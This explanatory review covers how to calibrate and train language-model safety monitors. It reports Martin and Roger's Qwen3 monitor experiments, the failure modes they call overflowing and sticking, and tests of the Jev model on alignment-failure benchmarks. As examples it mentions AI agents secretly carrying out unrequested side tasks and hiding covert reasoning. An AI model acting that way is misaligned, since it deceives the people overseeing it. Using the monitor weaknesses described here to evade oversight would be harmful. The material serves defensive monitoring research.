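These ECEs cover only the answer the model picked. The paper also reports a class-wise ECE, which checks the probabilities of all four options and is closer to what a monitor needs. By that measure, temperature scaling beat fine-tuning for all four models on the same sources. For Olmo, for example, the error was 0.036 with temperature scaling and 0.080 with fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning was better for three of the four models. An operator whose labels closely resemble the traffic may therefore gain little in calibration from fine-tuning, but these results suggest that fine-tuning calibrates better on new material.

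The paper derives a limit on this kind of repair, based on $A^*$, the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. A model whose accuracy $A$ is below $A^*$ is in what the paper calls the calibratable regime, and could reach an ECE of zero without losing accuracy. If $A$ is above $A^*$, the model is in the non-calibratable regime and its ECE can't be zero. In both regimes, some model with accuracy $A$ has a class-wise ECE of at most $2\,|A^* - A|$.

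$A^*$ is by definition the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero, so no model above it can have an ECE of zero. The paper doesn't give a way to find $A^*$ for a real architecture, so a developer can't tell in advance which regime a model is in.

For a yes-or-no monitor, the limit disappears if the operator can also rescale the scores. Replacing each score with the true share of harmful texts at that score makes the monitor perfectly calibrated. Flagging every text with a new score above 50% is then at least as accurate as any other rule based on the original scores. High accuracy therefore doesn't prevent calibration, although in practice the operator has to estimate those shares from limited labels.

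The experiments show that training alone can improve accuracy at the expense of calibration. When the paper's loss also covered the question text, accuracy on the same sources reached 90%, but calibration was poor. A second version of the method groups questions into bins by confidence and penalizes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. With this penalty, three of the models reached 83% to 85% accuracy with ECEs between 0.09 and 0.10. Their accuracy on ARC-Challenge was no better than after the simpler fine-tuning, so much of the extra accuracy was probably specific to the training sources. Training on the penalty alone produced random guessing with an ECE near zero.

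### Training on one kind of harm and testing on another

Such training doesn't help much if an operator needs labels for every new kind of harm. Martin and Roger tested whether training on one task carries over to others, using Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. They trained small sets of added weights, computing the loss only on the verdict token. The training data included 50,000 synthetic conversations about cyber attacks, 50,000 about chemical weapons, 25,000 film reviews, and transcripts of AI agents that sometimes carried out a side task nobody had requested. They held out two of the four agent environments for testing.

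A model trained only to recognize requests for help with cyber attacks also became better at spotting dangerous actions by agents. It achieved 75% of the improvement expected from training on agent transcripts. Training on less similar tasks helped less. Combining cyber examples with agent transcripts was also useful, and adding more cyber examples still improved the monitor when they outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1.

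Before training, the one-token scores were poorly calibrated. In Martin and Roger's plots, training generally left the log-odds better balanced and the harmful and harmless texts further apart. Their numbers show better ranking but don't include calibration error, so the plots are the only evidence that calibration improved.

Training a monitor on film reviews was surprisingly helpful for detecting covert reasoning, where a model secretly works on a maths problem while answering a biology question. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the starting monitor's extremely poor calibration on that task. But rescaling scores can't improve their ranking, so the training must have changed the order of the scores or separated tied ones. It may have taught the monitor to give its judgment in a single token.

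The results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that normally reasons before every answer, fit that explanation. When Martin and Roger forced it to give a verdict immediately, its rankings of texts were close to chance or worse, and training on single verdicts improved them considerably. The gains were small when the model reasoned first.

Training Qwen3-8B on single verdicts about cyber attacks raised the AUROC of the verdicts it gave after reasoning from 0.84 to 0.94, even though none of the training examples contained reasoning. Martin and Roger ran the monitor eight times on each transcript. Before training, the model detected an agent's side task in only some of the runs. After classification training, it detected the side task in nearly all of them and was more likely to give it a high score, so the score depended less on which chain of reasoning the model happened to write.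 Scores for harmless transcripts also rose slightly but stayed well below 50.

When the model used reasoning, this low-compute training did about as well as reinforcement learning on the same data. The best model had the single-verdict training followed by reinforcement learning. Martin and Roger had not tuned the reinforcement learning carefully, so these results don't show that it is unnecessary. They rewarded the model when its written score was on the correct side of 50. A score of 51 earned the same reward as a score of 99, so the reward did not encourage calibrated scores.

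They also found a way to train without labels. The model judged the texts with reasoning, learned to give the same verdicts without it, and then repeated the process with its improved judgment. After five rounds, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels. But if the first judgments favor one verdict, the training will probably preserve that bias, and the log loss will calibrate the scores to the biased labels.

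### What happens when instruction training follows

A developer may want to add classification examples to the training of a general chat model, but each example contributes only one token to the loss, while a chat reply contributes thousands. Martin and Roger combined 3,000 classification examples with 200,000 chat examples that averaged 4,000 tokens each, so only about one token in 270,000 was a classification label. When they shuffled the two sets together, most of the benefit disappeared.

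When all the classification examples came first, the model did about as well after chat training as a model trained only on classification. This held for all three model sizes, though the benefit lasted much better in the largest model than in the smallest. In a separate test on the smallest model, giving each verdict 125 times its normal weight also worked.

This doesn't show that calibration would survive preference tuning. Martin and Roger discarded the original chat replies and had each Qwen3 model write new ones, so the second stage trained each model on text it was already likely to produce. That stage used log loss and no reward, and afterwards they checked ranking but not calibration. A developer who follows classification training with RLHF or DPO would need to measure the scores again.

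The order also matters because classification training by itself can make a monitor ignore its prompt. After training on cyber attacks, the model also flagged chemical weapons and misinformation, even though the prompt asked only about cyber attacks. Martin and Roger call this overflowing. They call a second failure sticking. When they showed the trained model similar conversations but asked whether the user was French, it still answered yes to the cyber attacks, although it had answered correctly before training.

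A test on the original task would not reveal either failure. An operator who writes a new policy for a trained monitor could easily miss them, because the monitor would return plausible scores for the old policy. Later chat training largely corrected both failures but slightly reduced accuracy on the cyber task. The agent transcripts had not triggered sticking, probably because they looked so different from the training conversations. A sensible check is to give the monitor familiar texts with an unrelated question.

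Rewording the original question was much less of a problem. Performance stayed the same when Martin and Roger paraphrased the prompt or replaced "1" and "0" with "yes" and "no", and the model's scores for individual texts agreed better across formats than before training. The main weakness of the evidence is that nearly all of it comes from one family of models. Martin and Roger also chose the learning rate, which affected performance a lot, by its results on the agent test set, so the scores on that set are probably a little too high.

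### Jev and calibration on a new task

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a commercial model built around calibrated probabilities. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. *JevVibe* (2026) summarizes the developers' description of the training method, reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. The method is meant to produce accurate probabilities, whereas RLHF is meant to produce text that people prefer. TypeSafe has not published the training data or the reward.

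*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers on Jev and similar models, all published within nine days of Jev's release. It found no evidence that the special output format makes a model more accurate than reading the probabilities of ordinary answer tokens. In one matched test on scam calls, a Qwen3-4B model with ordinary fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.950, and a version with the special format had 0.972. Both had an ECE of 0.050 after temperature scaling. An operator with labeled data can apparently get most of the benefit by fine-tuning an open model in the ordinary way.

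A task without labels is a harder test. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on ten kinds of alignment failure, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking. They used 44 existing benchmarks and 7,193 examples of behaviour from five small language models. For most benchmarks, they inserted a short description of the failure into a standard question and read the probability of "yes".

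On the 31 benchmarks where this question could be used and both classes had enough examples, the median AUROC was 0.886 and the median ECE was 0.168. Some of that calibration error is noise, because many of the benchmarks are small, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have a median ECE of 0.074. But on 24 of the 31, the error was larger than chance could plausibly explain.

Jev's ECE was only 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Suppose a model's scores average 35% on each of two equally large sets of texts, and failures make up 20% of one set and 50% of the other. The average is right for the combined set but 15 points off for each set. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* points out that calibration supports estimates of averages but doesn't guarantee good decisions about single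 cases. Pooled calibration supports those estimates only for that particular mix of tasks, and an operator usually runs one task.

Jev's errors also differ from those of a typical chat model. Its scores tended to be too close to 50% on the yes-or-no question, but too extreme when Guo and colleagues added "undetermined" as a third option. A temperature fitted on one format would make scores on the other worse.

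Guo and colleagues attribute most of the calibration error to base rates. On a typical benchmark, Jev's average score was 12.5 points away from the true share of failures. They tried a standard correction that estimates this share from the unlabelled scores and adjusts every score to match, but it lowered the median F1 from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690. Base-rate corrections like this one assume that only the frequency of failures changes, but the definition of a failure may also change on a new task.

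One of their benchmarks is supposed to measure sycophancy, but its official label depends on whether the answer is wrong. By that label, 123 of the 150 replies are failures. Guo and colleagues relabelled the replies by whether the model had moved toward the user's suggestion, and it had done so in only 15. No set of scores for these replies could be calibrated for both labels. Training a model to be calibrated can't teach it what a new operator counts as a failure, or how often failures occur in that operator's traffic, unless the prompt or some labelled examples supply that information.

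Choosing Jev's threshold on ten labelled examples raised its median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. Most of the gain came from benchmarks where Jev ranked the texts well but rarely gave a score above 50%. On the eight benchmarks whose labels Guo and colleagues could validate, 50% was already a good threshold, and fitting the threshold on ten examples lowered F1 by 0.025. Their recommendation to use ten labels therefore seems too general, and an operator should check a fitted threshold on other labelled texts before adopting it.

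Ten labels are also far too few when harm is rare. If one text in ten is harmful, a random sample of ten has no harmful texts 35% of the time. If one in a thousand is harmful, this happens 99% of the time, and the operator would have to label the highest-scoring texts instead. Jev's scale is also too coarse for such traffic. According to Tang and Zheng, Jev gives only whole percentages and never went below 1% in 2.4 million answers, so even its lowest score would be ten times the average rate of harm.
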